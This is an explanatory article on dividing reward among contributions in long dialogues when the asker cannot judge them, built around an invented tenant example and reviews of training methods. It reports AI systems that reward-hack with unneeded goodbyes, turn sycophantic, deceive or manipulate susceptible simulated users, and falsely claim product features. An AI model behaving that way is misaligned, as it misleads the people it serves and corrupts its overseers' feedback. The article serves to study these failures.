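# Dividing reward among the contributions in a long dialogue when the asker cannot judge them

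## A vague question, many contributions and an asker who cannot grade them

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step of a process helped or hurt the final result. In a dialogue, the steps are contributions, meaning anything that somebody could credit on its own, such as a question, answer, correction or note. The result is how much better or worse off the dialogue leaves the asker, the person who brings the question and whom the dialogue is supposed to help. Whoever trains the AI system or pays the human helpers wants to divide the reward for that result among the contributions responsible for it. A contribution's share determines how strongly a system in training learns to repeat it, or how much a human helper is paid for it.

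The problem is older than language models, but they have prompted much new work on it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026. Much of that work concerns mathematics, coding or web navigation, where a program can often check at the end whether the system succeeded.

A dialogue about somebody's health or legal position usually has no such check. Ought, a research group founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, posed the problem for dialogues of this kind in 2017. Stuhlmüller's examples in *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* (2017) were a doctor diagnosing a new patient and a lawyer drawing up a plan for a client. Ought's *Dialog Markets* describes a scheme in which askers would pledge money towards vague questions and a market would divide it among the contributions according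 to how helpful they were. The group admitted that it was "unclear how to assign value to contributions in the first place", and proposed to judge a few in depth and predict the value of the rest.

### A tenant's question

In an invented example, a tenant writes, "My landlord is being unfair, what should I do?" Contribution A asks whether and when the landlord registered the tenant's deposit, and the tenant looks it up and answers. Contribution B explains a legal claim that fits the answer. Contribution C warmly reassures the tenant that they are right to be upset and that things will work out. The tenant likes C best, though it contains nothing they can use.

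### States, actions and the policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, treats a dialogue as a sequence of states and actions. The state is the situation in which the system has to choose, in the simplest case the transcript so far. The action is its next message. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of conversations with language models, write the whole dialogue as a trajectory

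τ = (q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, …, q_T, r_T),

where q_t is what the model receives at turn t and r_t is its reply. The history h_t is everything up to and including q_t. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule π(r_t | h_t) that gives each possible reply a probability in the light of that history. When the tenant has written one sentence and nothing else, a policy might put most of its probability on a reassurance and a little on a question about the deposit. Training shifts those probabilities.

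A turn is one message by one party, and it can hold several contributions. A lawyer could ask about the deposit and sketch the claim in the same message. Some contributions never reach the asker. In Stuhlmüller's design, people and programs work on a shared set of notes behind the conversation, and the asker cannot like or dislike most of their edits because they stay in the notes.

Li and colleagues distinguish conversations in which the transcript is fixed in advance from interactive ones, in which a reply changes what comes next. With a fixed transcript, a model only has to produce a good next line. The tenant's dialogue is interactive, since the registration date enters the transcript because somebody asked for it. A policy that never asks will seldom reach a state where anyone has good grounds to choose B, and its past dialogues would contain little evidence of what it had missed.

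### How a reward changes the policy

A session-level reward is one score, or one preference between two candidates, for a whole dialogue, while a turn-level reward is a separate score for each turn. Either can come from a human judge, but training uses far more dialogues than people can read. Developers therefore often use a reward model, trained on judges' past verdicts to predict the score a judge would give.

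Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the standard method of training chat models on human preferences simplifies this problem. Each episode consists of one prompt and one reply, so there is no reward to divide among turns. The reward model scores the reply as a whole, and the reply doesn't affect the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. This simplification no longer works when the reply is a question whose answer matters.

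The training step itself has the same shape in both settings. The trainer attaches a weight to each action and adjusts the model's parameters θ according to

change in θ ∝ weight × ∇ log π(action | state).

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, so a positive weight raises the action's future probability and a negative weight lowers it. The weight is usually the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than a baseline. Lambert writes this as Q(s, a) − V(s), the reward expected after taking action a in state s minus the reward expected from s on average. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action makes individual updates less noisy without changing the expected update.

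Somebody still has to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which takes the baseline from a group of samples. The trainer has the policy answer the same prompt several times (64 times per question in that paper's experiments), scores each answer, and computes

advantage of sample i = (score of i − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

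In the version that scores only the finished answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the sample receives that one advantage. The same rule applies to dialogues. If the policy produces two dialogues from the tenant's opening message and they score 10 and 2, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is 4 and the advantages are +1 and −1. Everything the policy wrote in the better dialogue becomes more likely, and everything it wrote in the worse one becomes less likely. Zhang points out that in tasks that run from ten to more than a hundred turns, a single wrong step at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

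### Four difficulties

The reward for the tenant's dialogue is hard to divide fairly for four separate reasons: the result comes late, the contributions depend on one another, the tenant lacks the expertise to judge them, and the question doesn't specify what would count as help.

The landlord may take months to answer a claim, and by then the tenant may have no reason to report back. In a talk on delegating open-ended work, Stuhlmüller gave the example of choosing which charitable causes to support, where outcomes can take ten years or longer to appear and still need interpreting. Training on such slow feedback is hardly practical, and a judge who scores the dialogue on the day it ends has to guess the outcome.

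Even when the result is known, the transcript may not show what caused it. Zhang proves this with a small construction, which the tenant's case can illustrate. Suppose a helper asks about the deposit in half of all such dialogues, choosing by something that never appears in the text, such as the tenant's tone on the telephone, and suppose every dialogue ends well. Perhaps the question rescued the dialogues that contained it and would have been harmless in the rest, which would make its average effect on the result +½. Or perhaps it made no difference where the helper asked it and would have spoiled the others, which would make its average effect −½. Both explanations fit the same transcripts, so no amount of reading them can tell us which is right.

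Dividing reward is hard when contributions depend on each other, even if the result is immediate and undisputed. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* describes somebody who sets aside $100 to improve a Wikipedia page and finds about 500 edits at the end of the month. Some change a single character, some are major revisions, and some undo earlier edits. A deletion can be vandalism or the groundwork for a rewrite, and only the surrounding edits show which. The tenant's dialogue has the same structure on a smaller scale. A question about a deposit is useless if nobody acts on the answer, and an explanation of a claim is worth much less if nobody has checked that the claim applies. We therefore can't find the combined value of such contributions by valuing each one separately and adding the results.

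The tenant also cannot tell good legal advice from bad. Stuhlmüller gives the example of a person deciding on laser eye surgery who receives two answers: one that the risk of complications outweighs the benefit, the other that the operation will pay for itself within ten years. Both look sensible to a layperson. Checking the reasoning instead of the conclusion helps little, because people delegate such questions to those who know more than they do. Stuhlmüller starts by assuming that the experts care nothing for the asker and only want the highest score, so they would exploit any gap in the asker's judgement.

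Automatic checking helps less here than in mathematics. Zhang observes that a grader can often verify a line of algebra by itself, but that the worth of asking a user for clarification is "subjective and context-dependent". Expert judges are an obvious remedy, but they are expensive. The Wikipedia budget of 20 cents an edit would buy very little of a specialist's time.

A lawyer could settle whether the claim is sound and still not know whether the tenant ought to bring it. A tenant who says "unfair" may want to recover money, get the heating repaired, or stay in the flat on decent terms with the landlord, and a claim that recovers the money could make it impossible to stay on those terms. Stuhlmüller contrasts winning a game of Go, where the board shows who won, with designing a great board game, where working out what "great" means is most of the job. Li and colleagues find the same openness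 in consultation and tutoring, where a user's intentions may start out unclear and shift during the conversation. An expert's verdict therefore cannot simply replace the asker's. The more suitable standard is the asker's informed judgement, meaning what this tenant, with their own aims, would think of a contribution if they had the relevant knowledge.

### What the three contributions are worth

Because the case is invented, we can stipulate the informed judgement. Suppose a fully informed tenant would value each possible set of contributions as follows.

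| Contributions in the dialogue | Value to the informed tenant |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A (question about the deposit) | 0 |
| B (explanation of the claim) | 2 |
| C (reassurance) | 0 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 0 |
| B and C | 2 |
| A, B and C | 10 |

B without A is the same explanation given without knowing the date. It has some value because it might fit the tenant's situation, but the tenant cannot rely on it. With A alone, the tenant has a date but doesn't know what to do with it. Together, A and B are worth 10, five times the value of B alone. C adds nothing to any set.

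The table compares each contribution with its absence, but other comparisons are possible. Zhang defines the credit of an action as the difference in expected result between that action and a stated alternative, with the situation beforehand and the procedure afterwards held the same. The credit therefore depends on which alternative is chosen. A's credit might be negative if A were compared with a better question.

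Since the values are given, the only remaining step is to divide the 10 that the full dialogue earned. An equal split gives A, B and C 3.33 each. If the split is used as payment, a third of the money goes to C, an empty message, which gives people a reason to write more of them. If whoever wrote C adds two more reassurances, the five contributions get 2 each and the three empty ones collect 6 of the 10.

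In training, GRPO does the equivalent of an equal split by applying a single advantage to a whole dialogue. Suppose that, of the two sampled dialogues, the one that scored 10 contained A, B and C, and the one that scored 2 contained only B. A and C both receive the better dialogue's +1, so training reinforces reassurance as strongly as asking about the deposit. B receives +1 in one dialogue and −1 in the other, although the tenant would have got nothing from either without it. With many more samples, the undeserved credit for C would tend to fade, provided that reassurances appeared as often in poor dialogues as in good ones. That can take a while because, as Lambert explains, updates based on a small number of sampled scores have high variance.

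Dividing reward by how much the tenant likes each message fails, and more data does not fix it. Suppose the tenant gives A 2 points, B 3 and C 5, and the trainer uses these as turn-level rewards. Relative to their mean of 3.33, A scores −1.33, B −0.33 and C +1.67, so the update makes the question (A) and the explanation (B) less likely and the reassurance (C) more likely. Ratings from other tenants with the same tastes push the policy in the same direction. Training removes A first because it has the lowest score. The value to an informed tenant then drops from 10 to 2, while the average rating per message rises from 3.33 to 4. If B is removed as well, the average rating reaches 5 and the value falls to 0.

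## What the asker's ratings, replies and later judgement reveal

An asker can rate a message with a single tap. Replying takes a little more effort, though most askers would have replied anyway, and they may need months to judge how the advice turned out. Researchers have tried to train models on versions of all three kinds of feedback.

### A rating on each message

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chat assistant partly on users' heart reactions to its responses. Users heart about one response in a thousand. The team chose hearts after checking which signals correlated with new users still being active in their second week. When a user's share of hearted responses on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Hearts are therefore some evidence that people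 come back, but that isn't quite the same as evidence that the assistant helped them.

The team then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns. Across ten versions of the assistant, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. During training, the team combined this reward with two others learned from expert annotators, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). They then compared three versions of the assistant on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

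| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. The larger gain is well supported, but it came with reward hacking, meaning that the policy raised its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The most heavily trained version wrote goodbyes when nobody was leaving. For example, it answered one user's gibberish with good wishes and "Bye!" turn after turn.

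The reason is a mistake in credit assignment. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the farewell gets the heart even if an earlier message solved the problem. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their responses with a question about half as often as the baseline. Many of the missing questions were probably polite offers of further help, but a policy that learns to end conversations is also less likely to ask the tenant about the deposit. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only on responses that already score well for helpfulness, but they had not yet tried this.

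OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It released an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked fine. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the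 harm came from the ratings.

Averages over many users can hide this kind of damage. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the susceptible ones. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Adding safety training, or using a second model to filter out problematic examples, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

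### Credit from the next reply

A reply is more common than a heart and usually says more. One way to turn it into a number, which *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) introduced, relies on the fact that a language model can assign a probability to any continuation of a conversation. If a response has helped, thanks should be a more likely continuation and a complaint a less likely one. The researchers wrote lists of positive follow-ups f⁺, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and negative ones f⁻, such as "That makes no sense!". The reward for a response r after the history h is

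reward(r) = average of log P(f⁺ | h, r) − average of log P(f⁻ | h, r),

where each average runs over one of the lists.

Suppose each list holds one sentence. After the explanation of the tenant's claim (B), the model might give the positive sentence a log-probability of −9 and the negative one −12, so B's reward is 3. After the reassurance (C), the figures might be −8 and −14, so C's reward is 6. No tenant has to reply, because the model estimates how users in general would react. If they prefer reassurance, the reward favours C.

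In the 2024 tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using the method with no extra training picked the preferred response in 66.4% of pairs, averaged over eight benchmarks. Scoring each response by its own probability gave 56.3%, and leaving either list out of the formula brought accuracy below 58%. Further training on written feedback raised the method's accuracy to 71.0%, compared with 76.3% for a reward model trained on about a million annotated pairs. The lists covered understanding, engagement and whether the response followed instructions. They had no category for correctness, and a user who can't spot an error would not complain about one anyway.

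Replies from real users have been of limited use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two large collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. Training on what users wanted, such as a clarification, as well as on whether they were pleased, improved results on a benchmark of short questions. It did not help on longer, more complex questions, which are closer to the tenant's situation.

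Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use the reply to credit a particular part of the dialogue. Their method is called Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment, or FACA. It treats everything the system does between two user messages as one segment, including any database searches, and credits that segment with the user's next reaction. The user in training is a simulator, a language model playing the part. Along with each message it produces a private label for what it is doing, which the system never sees:

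- +1 for confirming, closing the conversation or revealing information that the system asked for
- 0 for a vague or malformed reply
- −1 for asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing one's mind.

The trainer samples several dialogues from the same opening and compares the reactions at the same point in each:

advantage of a segment = outcome advantage + λ × (reaction − mean reaction) ÷ standard deviation of the reactions.

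The outcome advantage is the standard GRPO advantage. It is computed from a check of the final result and is the same for every segment in a dialogue. Zhao and colleagues set λ to 0.5 so that the result would usually outweigh the reactions.

If four sampled dialogues with the tenant all end equally well, the outcome advantage is 0 in each, so GRPO alone would provide no training signal. In two of them, the system starts by asking about the deposit and the tenant supplies the date, a reaction scored +1. In the other two, it starts by explaining the claim and the tenant asks what it means, which scores −1. The mean reaction is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the question gets +0.5 and the premature explanation gets −0.5. Ties like this are common. In the training logs, 39% of the groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one were all successes or all failures.

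Zhao and colleagues tested FACA on nine sets of customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family, where a program checks whether the system left the database in the right state. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training on the final result alone gave an average success rate of 34.7%, and adding the reactions raised it to 40.6%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 42.5% and 52.7%. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and FACA scored higher in all of them. In a separate single-run test, crediting reactions to the neighbouring segment or assigning the labels at random removed the gain, so the content and timing of the reactions both seem to matter.

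Most of the improvement came from telecom support, where the larger model's success rate on one set of tasks rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. In those tasks the user changes settings on their own phone and reports what happened. In some retail tasks FACA did worse than training on the result alone. Zhao and colleagues think a reaction is informative when the user can see what the preceding segment changed. This explanation fits the telecom results, though they did not test it separately. If it is right, the tenant's replies should help with A, because the tenant can look up the date, and much less with B, because the tenant can't tell whether B explains the law correctly. C would also get +1 if the tenant answered it with "yes, exactly". Nobody has yet shown that the labels can be recovered from the messages of real users.

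### Credit from changes in mood

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, reward a different kind of reaction. Their simulated user has a level of negative emotion and a level of trust and willingness to engage, which they call the relational state. Both run from 0 to 100, and the simulator updates them after every message. The reward for a turn is

turn reward = ½ × (fall in negative emotion ÷ 100) + ½ × (rise in relational state ÷ 100).

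The trainer subtracts the dialogue's average turn reward from each turn reward, multiplies the difference by 15 and adds the result to the outcome advantage. The differences within a dialogue add up to zero, so they shift credit between turns without raising or lowering the credit for the dialogue as a whole.

With invented numbers, the tenant's dialogue might look like this.

| Contribution | Negative emotion | Relational state | Turn reward | Difference from average × 15 |
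|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (question about the deposit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.75 |
| B (explanation of the claim) | −10 | +10 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| C (reassurance) | −30 | +20 | 0.25 | +2.00 |

If the dialogue had an outcome advantage of +1, C would receive +3, B +0.75 and A −0.75. Training would discourage A, the question that made the claim usable, even though the dialogue went well.

EIBench, however, is about managing emotions, and the method works there. A score of 0 means the user ends the conversation no better or worse than they began it, and 100 means they reach a realistic good outcome for the scenario. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model from −22.4 to +22.4. Without the turn rewards it reached only −4.9, and without subtracting the average it reached +10.0. The trained model scored +16.6 when a different simulator played the user, so part of the gain was specific to the simulator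 used in training.

The simulators agreed fairly well with people. Zhu and colleagues ranked the models using more than 4,000 human comparisons, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the training simulator's and 0.70 with the other simulator's. These figures exclude each simulator's own model, which it overrated.

The hardest scenarios were those where the system has to hold a boundary under pressure from the user. In these, all 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested left the user in a worse state than at the start. A lawyer who has to tell the tenant that there is no claim is in a similar position. For such scenarios, the benchmark requires only that the user become less frustrated and remain willing to talk, even if unhappy with the refusal. That is a sensible standard for delivering bad news, but it doesn't cover whether the news is true.

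### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Hearts, replies and moods all depend on what the asker can notice. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what follows from this mathematically. They assume an evaluator who sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever dialogue has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard preference training treats the evaluator as having seen everything. It therefore learns

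apparent value of a dialogue = Σ (probability the evaluator assigns to each possible course of events) × (its true value).

Suppose the tenant's claim has a deadline the tenant has never heard of, and half of all such claims are already too late. A claim made in time is worth 10, a late one costs the tenant 6 in fees, and making no claim is worth 0. A careful helper checks the date and recommends the claim only if there is still time, which is worth (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5 on average. A careless helper always recommends the claim and never mentions the deadline, which is worth (10 − 6) ÷ 2 = 2 on average.

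The tenant sees the careful helper's reasoning and values it correctly at 5. The careless helper recommends confidently, so the tenant assumes a 90% chance of success and values it at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4. Training therefore favours the careless helper. Collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of 8.4 more precise. Training would favour the careful helper only if the tenant put the careless helper's chance of success below about 69%.

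The general result rests on a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

In half of the careless helper's dialogues the tenant overestimates the value by 14.4, and in the other half underestimates it by 1.6, so the apparent value is 2 + 7.2 − 0.8 = 8.4. A policy that looks best but isn't has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is actually best. By the identity, it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation" and the decrease in underestimation "overjustification". Their theorem covers cases where the course of events fully determines what the evaluator sees.

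The careless helper is an example of deceptive inflation. Overjustification happens when the evaluator is too sceptical. Suppose that a short, correct recommendation is worth 10, but the tenant thinks there is an even chance that nobody checked it and it is worthless, and so values it at 5. Ten pages of legal references would prove that somebody checked, but reading them takes the tenant an evening and lowers the true value to 7. Training then favours the ten pages, because the tenant values them at 7 and the short recommendation at 5. Making askers more suspicious can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

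A trainer who knew exactly what the evaluator believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations of a system installing software. Training with the correction found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. But people's beliefs are hard to know, and even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough. If two outcomes always look the same to the evaluator, the trainer can learn only their weighted average from the ratings. For example, if the first outcome occurs 90% of the time and the second 10%, an average of 8.4 could mean they are worth 10 and −6, or 5 and 39. The theory also assumes that evaluators weigh probabilities correctly, which real evaluators often fail to do.

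There is direct evidence from medicine of how much laypeople miss. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do next, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

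Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others were told the right condition but didn't include it in their answer.

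The models in that study are now old, and people acting out a scenario may take less care than people who are ill. The study also measured decisions, not ratings. Still, someone who can't pick the right suggestion out of several is unlikely to reward it reliably. Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the human participants' failures, which is a reason for caution about results from FACA and EIBench.

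### A verdict after the consequences

The tenant who overrated the careless helper would change their mind on learning that the claim was too late. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, build training around this kind of hindsight. They simulate the consequences of advice, because waiting for real ones would be slow and exposing people to the results of bad advice would be unethical. The user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing this.

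This helps because an evaluator who rates the advice on the spot has to predict the outcome, and the assistant can get a better rating by making that prediction more optimistic. If the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user, false optimism no longer raises the rating. In the deadline example, the simulated claims would fail half the time, and the ratings would average 2 for the careless helper and 5 for the careful one.

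Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on online shopping. The assistant could see all the features of three products, while the user, who had a requirement such as 8K resolution, had to ask about them. When the researchers trained the assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the true value of the users' decisions fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Because a language model supplied the training ratings, the team also ran a study with 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on simulated hindsight.

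| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The true value of a decision was −1 if the product lacked what the buyer needed and 0 if the participant bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. Buyers showed regret by returning the product. Immediately after the interaction, participants rated the two assistants almost equally, although one was leading people into bad purchases. For that assistant, these ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of the decision.

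The participants found out within minutes whether a television had 8K resolution, but legal and medical advice is harder to simulate. Some errors are harmless. If the simulator had 80% of claims in time, instead of half, the careful helper would still win, by 8 to 6.8. But if it left out the deadline, every claim would appear to succeed, both helpers would score 10, and checking the date would earn no extra reward. The simulator needs at least as much information about deadlines as the advice it tests, or someone with that knowledge, such as a lawyer with a checklist, has to supply what is missing. It also needs information about what the tenant wants from the dispute. Liang and colleagues note that a simple simulation may be inadequate where consequences unfold over several stages.

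Real outcomes have a different gap, because some are never observed. In the shopping study, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but participants who bought nothing learned nothing more. A customer whom the assistant had talked out of a good purchase would never have found out. Similarly, a tenant wrongly told that there is no claim will probably drop the matter and may stay grateful for the advice. Luck also affects the outcomes that are observed. A sound claim can lose in court, and half of the careless helper's clients have no complaint. Averaging over many real or simulated cases reduces the effect of luck, but it can't fill in outcomes that nobody observes.

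Hindsight also judges the conversation as a whole, so somebody still has to divide its verdict among A, B and C.

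## Learning from one verdict on the whole conversation

A policy can learn from one verdict per conversation without anyone dividing that verdict among the messages by hand. If the trainer scores enough conversations, messages that lead to good conversations will on average receive more positive weight than messages that don't. The way the algorithm turns each verdict into message weights determines how quickly this happens and how often the wrong message gets credit in the meantime.

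### Comparing finished conversations

Suppose a judge has to choose between two opening replies to the tenant: the question about the deposit (A) and the explanation of the claim (B). On its own, A is worth 0 and B is worth 2, but A is the better opening if the helper goes on to use the tenant's answer. The judge can't know that yet. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about raters in general. Its algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), therefore estimates the long-run value of each message from comparisons of finished conversations.

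The starting point is a preference model,

P(x ≻ x′ | c) = probability that the judge prefers finished conversation x to finished conversation x′,

where both conversations begin from the same opening c. Most earlier methods convert such preferences into scores by assuming that P depends only on the difference between two hidden scores, r(x) − r(x′). That puts every conversation on one scale, which rules out judges who prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. MTPO uses the preferences directly and looks for

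π* = the policy π that maximises its lowest win rate against any rival policy π′.

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy beats it more than half the time. MTPO also subtracts a penalty, with weight α, for deviating from a reference policy μ.

To learn what to do at each turn, the algorithm needs a value for each message r after each history h:

Q(h, r) = expected chance that the finished conversation beats a rival one − α × expected drift from μ over the remaining turns.

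The current policy also produces the rival conversation, but starts it from the tenant's opening message rather than from h. A late message therefore gets a high value only if the whole conversation beats conversations that went differently.

In the tenant's case, suppose the policy produces four conversations equally often: A+B+C, worth 10; B+C, worth 2; B alone, worth 2; and A+C, worth 0. The contributions come in alphabetical order, the judge always prefers the more valuable conversation, and a coin flip decides ties. Without the drift penalty, A+B+C wins 87.5% of its comparisons, the two conversations worth 2 win 50%, and A+C wins 12.5%.

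As an opening, A has a value of (0.875 + 0.125) ÷ 2 = 0.5, the same as B, because the policy wastes the tenant's answer half the time. After A, however, the explanation has a value of 0.875 and the reassurance only 0.125. The update is

new probability of r ∝ μ(r | h)^(αη) × π(r | h)^(1−αη) × e^(ηQ(h, r)),

where η is the learning rate. With no penalty and η = 1, one update raises the chance of explaining the claim after asking from 50% to about 68%. Once the policy always explains after asking, A's value as an opening rises to 0.75 and B's falls to 0.25. So the question gets its credit later, after the policy has learned to use the answer.

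Lang, Calandriello and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium, with a bound on the remaining distance that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates. The proof assumes exact values for every history. With a language model, the trainer samples two conversations per opening and trains a second model to estimate the values, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

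The experiments used T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. In the main experiment, a simulated teacher had to teach a simulated student without knowing at the start how the student preferred to learn. Google's Gemini Ultra compared the conversations. With the larger model, the best version of MTPO beat a policy trained on comparisons of single messages in at least 93% of cases, and a policy trained on whole conversations through a conventional reward model in 86%. With the smaller model, both figures were about 72%.

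Judging single messages more carefully did not close the gap. In one baseline, the researchers continued the conversation to its end from each candidate message before comparing the two, but MTPO still won 63% of comparisons against this method, with a smaller model as the judge. They suspect that such estimates go out of date as the policy changes. No person judged any of these conversations. The judge's instructions emphasised clear, enthusiastic teaching that encouraged questions, and nobody tested whether students had learned anything.

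In a second experiment, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the price itself as the reward, reached an average of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 using only comparisons between conversations, so it lost little by not knowing how much the prices differed. MTPO learns whatever the verdict measures, even when, as here, that benefits the dealer at the customer's expense.

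### One advantage for every message

GRPO gives every message in a dialogue the same advantage, so it doesn't need the second model that MTPO uses to estimate values. The same four conversations have a mean score of 3.5.

| Conversation | Score | Advantage before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 10 | +6.5 |
| B+C | 2 | −1.5 |
| B | 2 | −1.5 |
| A+C | 0 | −3.5 |

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, here 3.84, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. Before that division, the average advantage is +1.5 for conversations that contain A, +1.17 for those that contain B, and +0.5 for those that contain C, which is worthless.

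C gets +0.5 because the only sampled conversation with both A and B also contains C. If the policy included each contribution half the time, independently of the others, then in a large sample the mean score would be 3 and the average advantages would be +2 for A, +3 for B and 0 for C. More samples remove the error in this case because C is as likely to appear in conversations with A and B as in conversations without them.

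Real helpers may well reassure people more often after advising them properly. If C appears in 80% of the conversations that contain both A and B, and in 20% of the others, the conversations with C average 6 while the overall mean stays at 3, giving C an average advantage of +3. A larger sample would make that figure more precise without correcting it, so rewarding helpers by this average would keep giving too much reward for reassurance.

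The training update is less vulnerable than the average, because conversations without C also affect it. When a conversation stops after A and B, its advantage of +7 makes stopping there more likely and C less likely. Since C already has a probability of 80% at that point, each conversation that includes it raises its probability with a weight of 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, and each conversation that stops lowers it with a weight of 7 × 0.8 = 5.6. The increases are four times as common as the decreases, so they cancel out on average.

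But this cancellation needs many conversations that reach the same point, and long dialogues soon diverge. In a small group, whether C is reinforced depends largely on chance. Zhang describes one possible consequence, an "echo trap". When researchers trained agents on a single score per episode, the agents settled into repetitive, safe behaviour.

### Predicting the verdict as the conversation unfolds

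A critic is a model that predicts the final score from the conversation so far. MTPO's value model is one example. If the prediction rises after a message, the message gets credit:

δ_t = r_t + γV(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t).

Here V(h_t) is the prediction before the message and V(h_{t+1}) the prediction after it. The term r_t is any reward given at that turn, and γ discounts later rewards. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual way to use a critic, adds up the current change and later ones:

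advantage of turn t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, the trainer relies entirely on the critic's next prediction. With λ = 1, the trainer uses the rewards that actually followed, which reduces the effect of the critic's errors but brings back more of the noise.

Suppose a critic has learned the average scores of the four conversations exactly. It predicts 3.5 at the opening, 5 after A, 10 after A and B, and still 10 after C. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, A gets +1.5, B gets +5 and C gets 0, which add up to the 6.5 that GRPO gave each of them. In the A+C conversation, C gets −5, because the helper offered reassurance when the tenant needed an explanation.

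A real critic has to learn these predictions from scored conversations. Zhang notes that this is notoriously difficult for language models, because the critic must reduce thousands of tokens to one reliable number. If the tenant supplies the scores and likes C, an accurate critic will predict a higher score after C and reward C. SWEET-RL, a method Zhang describes, gives the critic information the policy lacks, such as the correct answer, but someone still has to know that answer.

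Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, tested critics on systems that search Wikipedia to answer factual questions. Across seven sets of questions, GRPO with a reward only for the final answer averaged 35.1% correct. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm with a critic, averaged 43.2% with the same kind of reward. The average rose to 44.7% when PPO also rewarded each turn based on another language model's judgment of it.

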